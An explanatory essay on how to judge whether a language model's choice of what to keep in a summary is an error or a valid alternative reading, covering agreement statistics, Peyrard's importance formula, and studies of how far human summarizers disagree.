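# When a language model and people disagree about what matters in a text: model error or a valid alternative reading

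## What a salience judgment is, and four reasons why two can differ

Anyone who summarizes a text has to leave most of it out. Researchers in natural language processing call the decision about what to keep *content selection*. Large language models can summarize without being trained specifically for it, and they often keep different facts from those that people keep. But people also differ among themselves, so a difference between a model and a person does not by itself show that the model made a mistake. The person may have made one, the two summaries may have been written for different readers, or the text may allow several good summaries.

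Comparing two summaries requires a unit to count, and whole sentences are too large because a summary can include only part of one. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026) matched 32 English documents against five human summaries of each. It found that 10.8 percent of sentences had only some of their clauses in a summary, while 10.7 percent were included in whole. The usual measure is therefore the *content unit*, a piece of information about a clause long that a summary can include or leave out. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) showed how to find these units by comparing human summaries. In four summaries of reports on the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers stated that two Libyans were accused, and three dated the indictment to 1991. Although the wording varies, these are two content units, with weights of four and three for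 the number of summaries that include each.

A *selection* is the set of units that one person or model keeps. A *reference* is a person's summary or selection that researchers use as the standard for scoring or training a model.

*Salience* is how important someone judges a piece of information to be for a given reader and purpose. Zeldes and colleagues measure it by scoring each proposition from 0 to 5 according to how many of five summaries mention it. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) applies the same count to the people, places and things in a text, on the assumption that one writer may miss something important or mention something tangential, but that the same mistake will not recur across five summaries. Researchers can also ask a person or model directly how important something is. The answer is called *rated salience*, and it may differ between raters because of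 what they already know, their biases and their ideas of what importance is.

For language models, researchers can also measure *observed salience*, which they infer from what a model keeps as its summaries get shorter. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models summarized each document at five target lengths, from 200 words down to 10. For abstracts of medical trials, the summaries tended to include the condition under treatment even at 10 words, while the study design appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The paper also includes ratings by 18 experts but warns that they are not a gold standard, because people may not write summaries that match their ratings. A model could therefore disagree with people's ratings and still agree with the summaries those people would have written.

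### An invented drug trial

The following example is invented. A report of a drug trial contains six content units:

- A: the main result
- B: the condition and the patients
- C: the side effects
- D: the study design
- E: the funding
- F: how the drug works

The contents are realistic enough. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists results, participants, harms, design and funding among the things a report of a randomised trial should give. It has no separate item for how a drug works. But the checklist covers the full report, and it does not settle what to keep when there is room for only three units.

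Five people and two models each make one selection under the same instruction to keep three units, which allows 20 possible selections.

| Who | Selection | Units shared with ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | A, B, C | 3 |
| Family doctor | A, B, C | 3 |
| Researcher | A, B, D | 2 |
| Researcher | A, C, D | 2 |
| Journalist | A, B, E | 2 |
| Model 1 | A, B, D | 2 |
| Model 2 | A, D, F | 1 |

All five people keep A, four keep B, three keep C, two keep D, one keeps E and nobody keeps F. These counts are the *selection distribution*. The *human range* is the set of selections that competent people make for the same text under the same instructions. In this small group, it consists of ABC, ABD, ACD and ABE.

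A conventional evaluation would reduce the five people's choices to one reference by majority vote. A, B and C each have more than half the votes, so the reference is ABC, and model 1 is marked as missing the side effects. But model 1 kept the same items as one of the researchers, so any penalty for the model applies equally to that researcher. The majority also depends on who took part. If another researcher who picks ABD replaces one of the doctors, D rises to three votes and C falls to two. The reference becomes ABD, so model 1 gets a perfect score and the remaining doctor is marked as missing something.

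### Measuring agreement

Two people who each keep three units out of six will share some of them by luck. Chance-corrected agreement measures how far two or more judges agree beyond what luck would produce. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the usual formula:

(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the share of items on which the judges agree, and Ae is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* applies this formula to two judges and estimates chance agreement from how often each judge uses each category. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

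A doctor who keeps ABC and the researcher who keeps ABD agree on four of the six units (both keep A and B and drop E and F), so the observed agreement, Ao, is 0.67. Each keeps half the units, so by chance they would agree half the time. Kappa is (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot for real texts, because most of their content never reaches a summary. Zeldes and colleagues had annotators mark which propositions each summary mentioned, and the annotators gave the same answer for 93 percent of them. But around 90 percent of the propositions do not appear in the summaries, so two annotators who marked at random in that proportion would agree about 82 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.65, even though agreeing on whether a summary mentions something should be easier than agreeing on whether it matters. Some of the remaining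 disagreement was only about which of two statements of the same information to mark. On the clearest matches, kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.84 when choosing either duplicate counted as the same answer.

*Krippendorff's alpha* measures how much any number of judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It can handle missing data and treat some disagreements as worse than others. The formula is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For the five people in the drug trial example, alpha is 0.36.

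*Rank correlation* measures how similarly two judges order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If a doctor ranks six units A, B, C, D, E, F and a researcher ranks them A, B, D, C, E, F, Spearman's coefficient, the most common such measure, is 0.94. But if each judge selects only the top three, the selections are ABC and ABD, and kappa is 0.33. Two people can therefore hold nearly the same view of what matters and still appear to disagree substantially when a near-tie falls at the cut-off.

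High agreement does not show that anyone is right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

### Four explanations of a difference

A model's selection can differ from a reference for four reasons, and more than one can apply to the same pair of summaries.

The model may have erred by leaving out something the reader needed and putting nothing equally useful in its place. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* draws on 147 pieces of written feedback from 10 physicians about AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive, but where physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. The reader and purpose of a chart summary are fairly fixed, so leaving out a relevant clinical detail is simply an error.

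Recent evidence also suggests that good reference summaries deserve some deference. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), annotators ranked human reference summaries against the output of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which summaries were human. Depending on the model, the human summary ranked higher in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons. Human summaries also scored better on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, although annotators found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. A departure from a reference this good has a fair chance of being a real shortfall. However, an informativeness score covers a whole summary, so it doesn't show which omissions lowered it.

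The person may have made a mistake, or the reference summary may be poor. For years, the standard references for news summaries were the bullet points published beside CNN and Daily Mail articles and the bold opening sentences of BBC stories. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found that human raters liked these references less than the output of most automatic systems. Raters judged the BBC references faithful to the article only 37 percent of the time, against 97 percent for an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. One reference for an article about a £140,000 handbag omits the price but names two celebrity fans of the brand. Summaries by a freelance writer and a GPT-3 model both included the price, but would score lower against that reference because they left out the celebrities' names.

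Individual judgments can be faulty too. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an *annotation error* as a label that someone gives for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. Four annotators decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every answer. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, which had been anonymized, and did not endorse about one in nine of their own. But much of the variation was not error, since the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each after the removal of labels that their own writers no longer supported.

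Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term *human label variation* for these better-founded differences, and preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Plank was thinking mostly of tasks with a fixed list of labels, but the point seems, if anything, easier to accept for summaries, since nobody expects two writers to produce the same text.

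The model and the person may have served different readers or purposes. A doctor who prescribes the drug needs to know the side effects, a researcher needs the design to judge how far to trust the result, and a journalist may want to know who paid. Nenkova and Passonneau denied that a text has one correct representation of its content, because summarizers differ so much in knowledge and goals. If so, model 1's choice of D over C is sensible in a summary for researchers but a serious omission in one for a patient deciding whether to take the drug.

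Two judgments may also differ because several selections are equally good. In a simple case from Nenkova and Passonneau, two content units matter most, four others tie for the next place, and the summary has room for four. Every good summary contains the top two and any two of the other four, so there are six equally good summaries. Two writers with the same reader in mind could share only half their content without either being wrong.

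Pooled results make it hard to tell free choice from a difference between readers. Zhang and colleagues had annotators choose between summaries by freelance writers and summaries by a GPT-3 model. The group as a whole liked both equally, and agreement on which was better barely exceeded chance (an alpha of 0.07). But individual annotators had stable preferences, which suggests that at least part of the disagreement came from differences in taste rather than indifference.

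A selection is a *legitimate alternative reading* if it differs from the reference because it was made for a different reader or purpose, or because several selections were equally good. Such a selection is also a *valid selection*, meaning that it serves some stated reader and purpose about as well as any other of the same length. The reader and purpose must be stated because one could invent a reader to justify any three units.

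How much disagreement counts as error depends on whether there is one truth for everybody. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model in which a label is a true value plus an error, and the true value depends only on the item. The error comes from the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing disturbances such as fatigue. Under that model, a researcher who consistently prefers study design to side effects has a bias. The paper also allows for tasks in which the true label differs from one annotator to another, and there the same preference can be part of the truth. An analyst who assumes a single truth has therefore ruled out, before looking at any summaries, that two readers can legitimately differ.

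The seven selections alone cannot show whether either invented model made an error or gave a valid alternative reading. Model 1 matches a researcher, but the match does not establish that its selection was based on a researcher's needs, or any reader's. Model 2 looks worse because it kept F, which no person kept, and its kappa with the majority choice is −0.33. But the researcher who chose ACD and the journalist who chose ABE also have a kappa of −0.33 with each other, and model 2 agrees with either researcher exactly as well as the doctors do. Five people are a small sample of those who might read a trial report, and a pharmacology student might well have kept F, though model 2 may equally have kept it for no reason that would help any reader.

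## How importance depends on the reader, the purpose and what is already known

In *Automatic summarising*, Karen Sparck Jones (1998) rejected the general-purpose summary as an *ignis fatuus*, a false light that leads travellers astray.

In Sparck Jones's account, what makes a summary good depends on three groups of factors. *Input factors* describe the source: its length, structure and genre, the knowledge it assumes, and whether it is one document or several. *Purpose factors* cover the audience, the use and the situation, which is "tied" if the writer knows in advance who will use the summary, when and for what, and "floating" otherwise. *Output factors* describe the summary itself, such as how much of the source it covers and whether it reports the source's findings or only its topic. Sparck Jones considered purpose the most important of the three. Even a seemingly neutral summary, such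 as an author's abstract, assumes that its readers know about as much as readers of the full paper, which is reasonable in a journal but would fail in a leaflet for patients.

One of Sparck Jones's examples is a service that sends librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. Librarians vary widely and may never see the original review, so the summary should cover all of it and convey the reviewer's attitude. The proper test is whether librarians who read the summaries make the same purchases as they would after reading the reviews. Comparing the summaries with human ones is only a rough preliminary check, because a human summary may not be the best one.

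A later review with the same main title, *Automatic summarising* (Spärck Jones, 2007), adds that purpose usually narrows the choices without settling them. For example, when people only need to decide whether a search result is worth opening, very different summaries work equally well. A system's summary can therefore differ from a human one and be just as fit for its purpose. The review also attributes some human disagreement to the instructions, since "mark important source content" is unavoidably vague. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020), an attempt to bring users into the research, found that purpose factors still received little attention.

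Psychologists have varied a reader's purpose while keeping the text the same. Pichert and Anderson (1976), in *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, had students read stories from one of two assigned perspectives or with no assigned perspective. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* describes the same researchers' 1978 experiment, in which people read about two boys playing in a house, either as a home buyer or as a burglar. After recalling the story once, they switched perspectives and remembered more details that suited the new one, which they had evidently taken in the first time but not reported. This suggests that people can leave out details they noticed, although recalling a story is a different task from summarizing it.

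### Peyrard's formula

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, put part of this into mathematics. The model represents a text as a probability distribution over small pieces of information, which can be the content units of the drug trial. A unit's probability is its share of the text, for instance how often it occurs. There is one distribution for the summary, S, and one for the source document, D. A third, K, represents what the reader already knows, with high probabilities for familiar units. Peyrard uses them to define three quantities:

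- *Redundancy* is the highest possible entropy minus the entropy of the summary. Entropy, −Σ S(u) log S(u), is higher when a summary spreads its space evenly over more units. A summary that gives A, B and C once each has an entropy of 1.58 bits, while one that gives A twice and B once has 0.92.
- *Relevance* is Σ S(u) log D(u). It is high when the summary spends its space on what is prominent in the source.
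- *Informativeness* is −Σ S(u) log K(u). It is high when the summary spends its space on what the reader does not know.

The next step is to find the importance of a single unit from its share of the source, d, and its share of the reader's knowledge, k. Peyrard sets four conditions. Of two units with the same d, the less familiar one must be more important. Of two with the same k, the one more prominent in the source must be more important. The logarithm of importance must be a weighted sum of the logarithms of d and k, plus a constant. Finally, the importance of all the units must add up to 1. Only one family of formulas meets all four:

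importance = (1/Z) × d^α / k^β

Z is the number that makes the total 1. The positive weights α and β set how much relevance and informativeness count. Many other formulas rise with d and fall with k, so the choice of this one depends mostly on the third condition. Peyrard justifies that condition by its consistency with Shannon's information theory, in which amounts of information add up. This mathematical reason doesn't establish that readers' needs combine in the same way.

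A good summary should match the importance distribution as closely as possible. Its score is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between S and that distribution, which measures how far S departs from it. The highest possible score is 0, for a perfect match. Apart from a constant, the score equals α × relevance + β × informativeness − redundancy.

### Two readers of the drug trial

Suppose a doctor and a researcher read the invented drug trial. They know the same amount about every unit except two. The doctor has read the trial's protocol and knows the study design (D), while the researcher worked on earlier trials of the drug and knows its side effects (C). All the numbers are invented, and α and β are both 1.

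| Unit | d (source) | k (doctor) | d/k (doctor) | k (researcher) | d/k (researcher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main result | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| B: condition and patients | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| C: side effects | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| D: study design | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| E: funding | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| F: how the drug works | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

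Each unit's importance is its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios, 9.4. If a summary gives equal space to three units, the best selection is the three with the highest ratios, which are A, B and C for the doctor and A, B and D for the researcher. C and D have the same weight in the source, so the selections differ only because the two readers already know different things.

The next table gives the scores, in bits, of five selections for these two readers and for a third whose knowledge is spread evenly over the six units (k is 1/6 for each). Higher scores are better.

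| Selection | Doctor | Researcher | Reader with even knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | −0.26 | −1.12 | −0.68 |
| ABD | −1.12 | −0.26 | −0.68 |
| ACD | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.82 |
| ADF | −1.89 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| BEF | −2.09 | −2.09 | −1.40 |

BEF, which leaves out the main result, is the worst of the five for every reader. For the third reader, ABC and ABD tie exactly. Peyrard uses the entropy of the importance distribution to indicate how many good summaries a text allows. The entropy is 2.17 bits for the doctor and the researcher and 2.47 bits for the third reader, out of a maximum of 2.58.

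The values of k must add up to 1, so they show only which units a reader knows better than others. An expert who knows all six units thoroughly and a beginner who knows none have the same even distribution, so the formula recommends the same summary for both. The formula also has no separate term for what a reader needs. Peyrard represents a query or a personal interest by lowering k for the units concerned, as if the reader did not know them. k would therefore have to be lowered for a doctor who knows the side effects well but wants them in the summary as a reminder.

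The bigger problem for identifying errors is that almost any selection has some K that would justify it. Model 2 in the earlier example chose ADF, which does badly for the doctor and the researcher. But ADF is the best choice for someone who already knows about the patients, side effects and funding (k of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.22) and knows much less about the result, the design and how the drug works (0.10, 0.05 and 0.03). To test a model fairly, evaluators have to settle K before they look at its selection.

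Peyrard leaves K, α and β open and suggests finding the values that best reproduce human judgments. Averaging over many people and topics would give a general K, while averaging over one person's judgments would give a personal one. Fitting the formula this way could make it better at predicting what people choose, but it could not then serve as independent evidence that they chose well.

Peyrard tested the formula on summaries from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conferences, using single words as a crude stand-in for units of information. The formula's scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.294 with human scores for content, against 0.225 for the best existing method. However, K was uniform in that test, which reduces the formula to the source distribution alone, so the result is little evidence about how well the formula models a reader. In a second test, summaries had to update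 readers who had already seen ten earlier articles, and K came from those articles. The correlation was 0.211, against 0.205 for a 1969 method that scores sentences by features such as position, word frequency and overlap with the title. The part of the theory about prior knowledge therefore has limited support.

Researchers still use Peyrard's definition. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, cite it and describe importance as dependent on the task and its communicative goals. But their measure is a form of observed salience, based on how often each word appears in ten summaries of different lengths. It has no term for the reader, so anyone using it to judge whether a model should have kept something must specify the reader and purpose separately.

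### What could make "C matters more than D" false?

Suppose the doctor says that side effects matter more than study design, and the researcher denies it. Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of dispute through matters of taste, such as whether a food is tasty. They disagree about whether the two people contradict each other and whether one of them must be wrong.

According to *contextualism*, the claim has an unstated part. The doctor means that C matters more for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe, and the researcher means that D matters more for someone judging the evidence. Both can be right. The main objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that the disagreement disappears, because there is no longer a single claim that one person accepts and the other rejects. This matters little when two people have different readers in mind, but it is a more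 serious problem if they are writing one abstract together. They may agree about what each kind of reader needs and still disagree about what to print, and a contextualist has to treat this as a further dispute about whom the abstract should serve.

Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, raises another difficulty. Someone who thinks on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and changes their mind by Wednesday, will say that Monday's belief was false. If the belief had only been about the person's preference at the time, it would have been true. Kölbel thinks every version of contextualism has a problem of this sort. But a claim about importance can implicitly refer to something other than the speaker's preference, such as what would help doctors decide whether to prescribe. A doctor can be sincerely wrong about that and later admit it.

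*Relativism* keeps a single claim and lets its truth vary with the standard of whoever assesses it. "C matters more than D" is then true by the doctor's standard and false by the researcher's, and because both are judging the same claim, they contradict each other. The philosopher John MacFarlane has developed the best-known version. The main objection is about what speakers should aim at. People normally make claims to pass on beliefs, but if Sam likes apples and persuades Dean, who doesn't, that apples are tasty, Dean ends up with a belief that is false by Dean's own standard. In reply to a related objection, MacFarlane says that speakers commit to either defending a claim when challenged or giving it up. This seems a poor fit for summaries, because their readers rarely get to challenge the writer, yet those readers' needs are the ones that should count. Ferrari argues separately that someone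 who holds a standard cannot coherently regard an opponent's contrary judgment as on a par with their own, so the doctor, judging by the doctor's standard, still has to call the researcher's claim false.

Kölbel defines a *faultless disagreement* as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. The obvious objection is that this cannot happen. If C matters more than D, the researcher believes something untrue, and if it does not, the doctor does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. Kölbel responds by redefining a mistake as believing something that is untrue from one's own perspective. That makes the position a form of relativism, so it has relativism's problems.

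In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) keeps the ordinary notion of truth by arguing that in at least some faultless disagreements one person believes something false, but neither is to blame because both followed the norms for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds this type of view puzzling because it is unclear how someone with all the relevant evidence and no errors in reasoning could arrive at a false belief. The puzzle is milder for summaries, since writers seldom have all the evidence about what their readers know or will do.

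Even Kölbel does not treat every disagreement about taste as faultless. Someone who ranks two actresses after forgetting what one of them looked like has made a mistake, and so has a researcher who ranks side effects low after overlooking a death in the trial. It would also be a mistake to decide whether disagreements about importance can be faultless by classifying the word "important". In *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, Davies (2021) argues against the common assumption that only special kinds of words allow faultless disagreement.

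Calling a disagreement faultless too quickly can lead people to ignore a good reason to reconsider. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* argues that the faultless disagreements relativists describe never rationally require either side to reconsider. But a doctor who leaves out the study design, then learns that five colleagues writing for the same readers all kept it, has good reason to reconsider that choice.

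Contextualism is the most useful of these accounts for comparing summaries, mainly because an instruction can state the reader and purpose that would otherwise be implicit. "C matters more than D for a family doctor deciding whether to prescribe" is then a claim that can be false like any other. As in the librarian test, we can check it by giving some doctors a summary with C and others a summary with D, and seeing which group more often makes the decision it would have made after reading the full report. If the group with D does better, the claim is false, however many people believe it.

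### What stays open once the reader is fixed

People agree more about what matters in a text when they are given a purpose. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), annotators who summarized whatever they considered most important produced an average of only 0.627 sentences per article that at least three of them agreed on. When they had to answer three given questions about each article, the average rose to 1.392. But people can still disagree often when the purpose is stated. In *ASPECTNEWS* (2021), five annotators selected sentences about one stated aspect of a news story. All five agreed on just 6.8 percent of the selected sentences, and 19.6 percent were chosen by only one annotator. Pilot studies had shown that annotators were often unsure how notable something had to be to be included, and the researchers kept the disagreements in their evaluation, which they regarded as inherent to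 the task. Some may still have been mistakes, since carelessness and close calls can both lead to a low vote count.

Once we fix the reader, purpose, length and prior knowledge, we can rule out some selections. A summary for the doctor that keeps the funding and drops the main result is worse than ABC, so a model that produces it has made an error. Other selections can still tie, as ABC and ABD do for the reader with even knowledge, and a model that chooses either one has not made an error.

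Someone also has to set the weights, by deciding how much new information matters compared with a faithful picture of the source. If the doctor's summary had room for only two units, the formula would select A and C with β at 1, but A and B with β at 0.25. A detailed purpose may settle the weights, but often the writer cannot know the purpose in enough detail, because people use summaries later, in circumstances nobody fully foresaw.

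Knowing each reader's needs also doesn't determine whom to serve when several people share one summary. For an audience of one doctor and one researcher, ABC and ABD have the highest average score, −0.69, but each gives one of the two readers −1.12. ACD gives both readers −0.92, which is a lower average but the best score any summary achieves for the worse-served reader. Two editors can agree on every number in the table and still choose different summaries if one prefers the higher average and the other prefers the fairer split.

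## How far people disagree with one another about what to include

People disagree about what matters even when they only have to pick sentences from an article. *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared people's selections with those of early summarizing programs, which relied on an article's most frequent words. The people agreed with one another more than they would have by chance, but their selections varied considerably more than the programs', which were almost identical. The people's selections had very little in common with the programs'. The programs' consistency is weak evidence of quality, because they all used versions of one method and would probably have produced similar selections even if the method were poor.

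Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, found that people agreed poorly both with one another and with their own earlier selections. Resnick inferred that an article probably has no single representative set of sentences and may have many equally representative sets.

The finding about self-agreement is the more informative of the two. A doctor and a researcher may pick different sentences because they want different things from an article, but one person usually wants the same things both times. Near-ties between sentences would explain the result, as Resnick supposed, but so would inattention. An article can also state the same fact twice, so someone can pick a different sentence each time without changing their mind about what matters.

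Training and written guidelines do not remove the disagreement. In *Artemis* (2020), five trained judges rated the sentences of each document, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46. For the shortest summary, each judge could keep at most three sentences, and on average only 1.3 sentences per document had the support of three or more judges. Four developers who had helped to design the method and its guidelines also judged ten documents, and kappa between the two groups was 0.43.

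Lin and Hovy reported a score of only 0.40 for the agreement between people's 100-word summaries in a 2001 evaluation. When people write summaries in their own words, differences in wording can hide agreement about content. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the low score, though, because the best possible 100-word extracts from the articles would have scored 0.65.

### Fifty summaries of one news report

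Two or three summaries of a text can show that people disagree, but it takes many more to show how their choices are distributed. In *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), van Halteren and Teufel analysed 50 summaries of a single BBC report, about 600 words long, on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Forty of the writers were Dutch students and ten were researchers with native or near-native English. All were asked to write a general summary of roughly 100 words.

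The analysis divides the summaries into *factoids*, content units whose size depends on the summaries. Two pieces of information count as one factoid if they always occur together, and as two if any summary gives only one of them. The statement that the police arrested a white Dutch man contains five factoids: the arrest, the role of the police, and the suspect's colour, nationality and sex. If every summary that gave the suspect's nationality had also given his sex, and vice versa, "Dutch man" would have been one factoid. Fortuyn's wish to become prime minister fills a whole sentence but is one factoid, because no writer gave only part of it. This method relies less on the analyst's intuition than choosing the units in advance, although each new summary may change the list of factoids.

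Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids. The 50 summaries contained 256 different factoids, and the total was still rising as the researchers added the last summaries. The next table shows how many factoids pass various thresholds.

| Share of summaries | Factoids | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | Fortuyn's murder |
| At least 90% | 5 | also that he was a politician and died by shooting |
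| At least 75% | 11 | also his nationality and right-wing politics, the coming election, the threats against him and the arrest of a suspect |
| At least 50% | 19 | also the place, his campaign on immigration, his good prospects, the shocked reactions and the halt to campaigning |
| At least 30% | 45 | also the number of shots, his views on Islam, his bodyguards, the chase and the unknown motive |

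A few careless writers cannot explain the lack of consensus. One is enough to break unanimity among 50 people, but lowering the threshold to 90 percent adds only two factoids. The other 211 factoids each appear in fewer than 30 percent of the summaries.

Some of the variation is in how much detail people include, rather than which subjects they cover. Seventeen writers mentioned that Fortuyn was outspoken about race or religion. Sixteen of the summaries specified Islam or Muslims, 14 mentioned negative remarks about Islam, and nine reported that he had called it a backward religion. Counting only the last detail would suggest that nine writers covered the subject, when 17 did.

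Van Halteren and Teufel concluded that a graded order of importance fitted this text best, with no consensus among the writers but some factoids chosen much more often than others. They also considered whether everyone agreed on most of the content, whether the writers formed camps that each had their own consensus, and whether the choices were random. The counts in the table rule out general agreement and randomness. To look for camps, the researchers plotted the summaries so that those with similar factoids lay close together, and they found only a few small clusters.

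The search for camps was a weak test, though, because most of the writers were Dutch students, who had much in common as readers and probably already knew a lot about Fortuyn. A group of journalists, immigration lawyers and foreign tourists might have split into clearer camps.

### How the reference changes the ranking

To measure how much the choice of reference matters, van Halteren and Teufel treated their 50 human summaries as if they were the output of 50 systems. They took one as the reference, ranked the summaries by the factoids they shared with it, then repeated this with a different reference. The rank correlation between two such rankings averaged 0.20 and ranged from −0.51 to 0.85.

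Combining references makes the ranking more stable, but slowly. Van Halteren and Teufel drew two random sets of summaries, built a consensus summary from each, and compared the resulting rankings. The correlation averaged 0.40 with five summaries per set and 0.53 with ten. It reached 0.90 only with 95 per set, a size they could simulate by letting the same summary occur in a set more than once. The correlation was higher for the ten researchers' summaries, at 0.74 for sets of ten, so Van Halteren and Teufel estimated that 30 to 40 summaries of that quality would be enough to reach about 0.90.

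Teufel and van Halteren repeated the work with a second text in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, using 20 human summaries of an article about the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. They weighted each factoid by the number of reference summaries that contain it, as Nenkova and Passonneau's pyramid method does with content units. Rankings based on one reference each now had an average correlation of 0.48. The correlation passed 0.8 with 11 references and 0.9 with 19, and they now estimated that a stable ranking needs 20 to 30. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the text, because the scoring had also changed and the ranked summaries now included 16 written by machines. If those summaries differed more in quality than the human ones, they would have been easier to rank consistently.

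Few evaluations can collect 20 references for every text. Evaluators usually argue that errors due to one person's preferences average out over many texts, and Teufel and van Halteren accept that this may work for ranking systems. In search, for instance, people disagree about which documents are relevant, yet the ranking of search engines hardly depends on whose judgments the evaluators use. But an average over many texts shows only which system does better overall. Teufel and van Halteren expect to need about 20 to 30 references for a text before they can tell a developer that a particular summary of it left out something vital. Whether a model's omission was an error is a question about a particular summary, so a large collection of texts with one reference each does not help much.

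### Why people agree more about who than about what

More recent work uses fewer summaries of each text but many more texts. For *GUM-SAGE*, Lin and Zeldes (2025) used 213 documents from GUM, a collection of English texts. The documents are of 12 kinds, from academic articles to conversations, and each has five one-sentence summaries of at most 380 characters. The instructions were fairly specific: a summary should stand in for reading the text, concentrate on who did what to whom, and add when, where and how if there is room. Lin and Zeldes scored each *entity* (a person, place or thing) by how many of the five summaries mention it. Zeldes and colleagues later scored propositions the same way.

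According to Zeldes and colleagues, entity scores form a U shape, in which most entities appear in no summary and the next largest group appears in all five. But the number of propositions falls steadily as the score rises, so among propositions that appear in any summary, the largest group appears in only one.

The entity figures in *GUM-SAGE* support a weaker version of the U shape. Averaged across the 12 kinds of text, about 86 percent of entities score 0. Scores of 1 and 2 together account for 8.9 percent, scores of 3 and 4 for 2.8 percent, and a score of 5 for 2.1 percent. The curve appears to rise at the end, since a score of 5 is more common than the average of 3 and 4. But an entity that appears in any summary is more likely to score 1 or 2 than 5. Language models also contributed to these figures. For the 165 training documents, one person wrote one of the five summaries and four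 language models wrote the others.

The difference probably arises because one entity takes part in many propositions. In the invented drug trial, the drug appears in the main result, the side effects and the account of how it works. If one writer had kept only the side effects and another only the mechanism, their summaries would have shared no propositions, but both would have mentioned the drug. Two summaries can therefore be about the same people and things but give different facts about them, so a measure that counts shared names will overstate how far the writers agree.

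The figures for propositions give a rough estimate of how much the writers agreed. Each summary covers about 10 percent of a document's propositions. If all five writers had chosen the same propositions, about 10 percent would have scored above 0. If each had chosen at random, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, would have. In the pilot, 28 percent did, which is about halfway between perfect agreement and chance. This fits the 1961 result that people's choices are far from both random and uniform.

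People's choices were also hard to predict from the text. Zeldes and colleagues built a statistical model that used each proposition's position, length and place in the structure of the argument. Propositions central to that structure were clearly more likely to appear in summaries, but the model's predictions of whether a proposition would appear in any summary were correct only 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.3 percent for always guessing "no". These predictors leave most of the variation unexplained, though better ones may exist.

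### Disagreement about matching and disagreement about importance

All these counts also depend on annotators judging whether a summary mentions a given unit, which is called *alignment*. If annotators align badly, two writers who chose the same content may seem to have chosen differently.

Alignment is easiest for entities. In Lin and Zeldes (2024), *GUMsley*, annotators agreed 98 percent of the time on whether an entity appeared in a given summary. The paper gives a kappa of 0.978, which seems too high. Only about 7 percent of entities in the collection appear in a summary, so chance agreement is about 87 percent and kappa should be nearer 0.86, which is still good. In an earlier study, crowd workers were asked which entities were salient. They agreed only about 63 percent of the time, and the researchers discarded nearly a fifth of the labels as untrustworthy. The crowd workers may have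 been less careful, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people agree much less about which entities are important than about which ones appear in a summary.

Results for factoids are similar. Teufel and van Halteren agreed well on which summaries contained the factoids on a finished list, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87 for the two texts. They agreed less on how to draw up the list (0.70), though agreement rose to 0.81 after each saw where the other had differed and could correct slips without discussion. Judging how much of one passage's content another passage conveys is harder. In an official evaluation of summarizing systems, assessors who happened to judge the same pair of passages twice gave the same answer only 82 percent of the time.

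Propositions are difficult mainly when a summary combines several statements. In the pilot by Zeldes and colleagues, one summary mentioned a family, while the source listed its members and described the mother in two separate clauses. One annotator chose the clause that came first and another chose the clause with less extra information, but neither was judging whether the mother mattered. Ignoring cases in which a summary combines several propositions raised kappa from 0.65 to 0.74, the largest single improvement.

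Alignment errors therefore add some noise to the counts, more for propositions than for entities or factoids. This noise is too small to explain why only 19 of 256 factoids appeared in half the summaries of the Fortuyn report. Most of that variation must come from differences in what the writers chose to include.

### What the variation is made of

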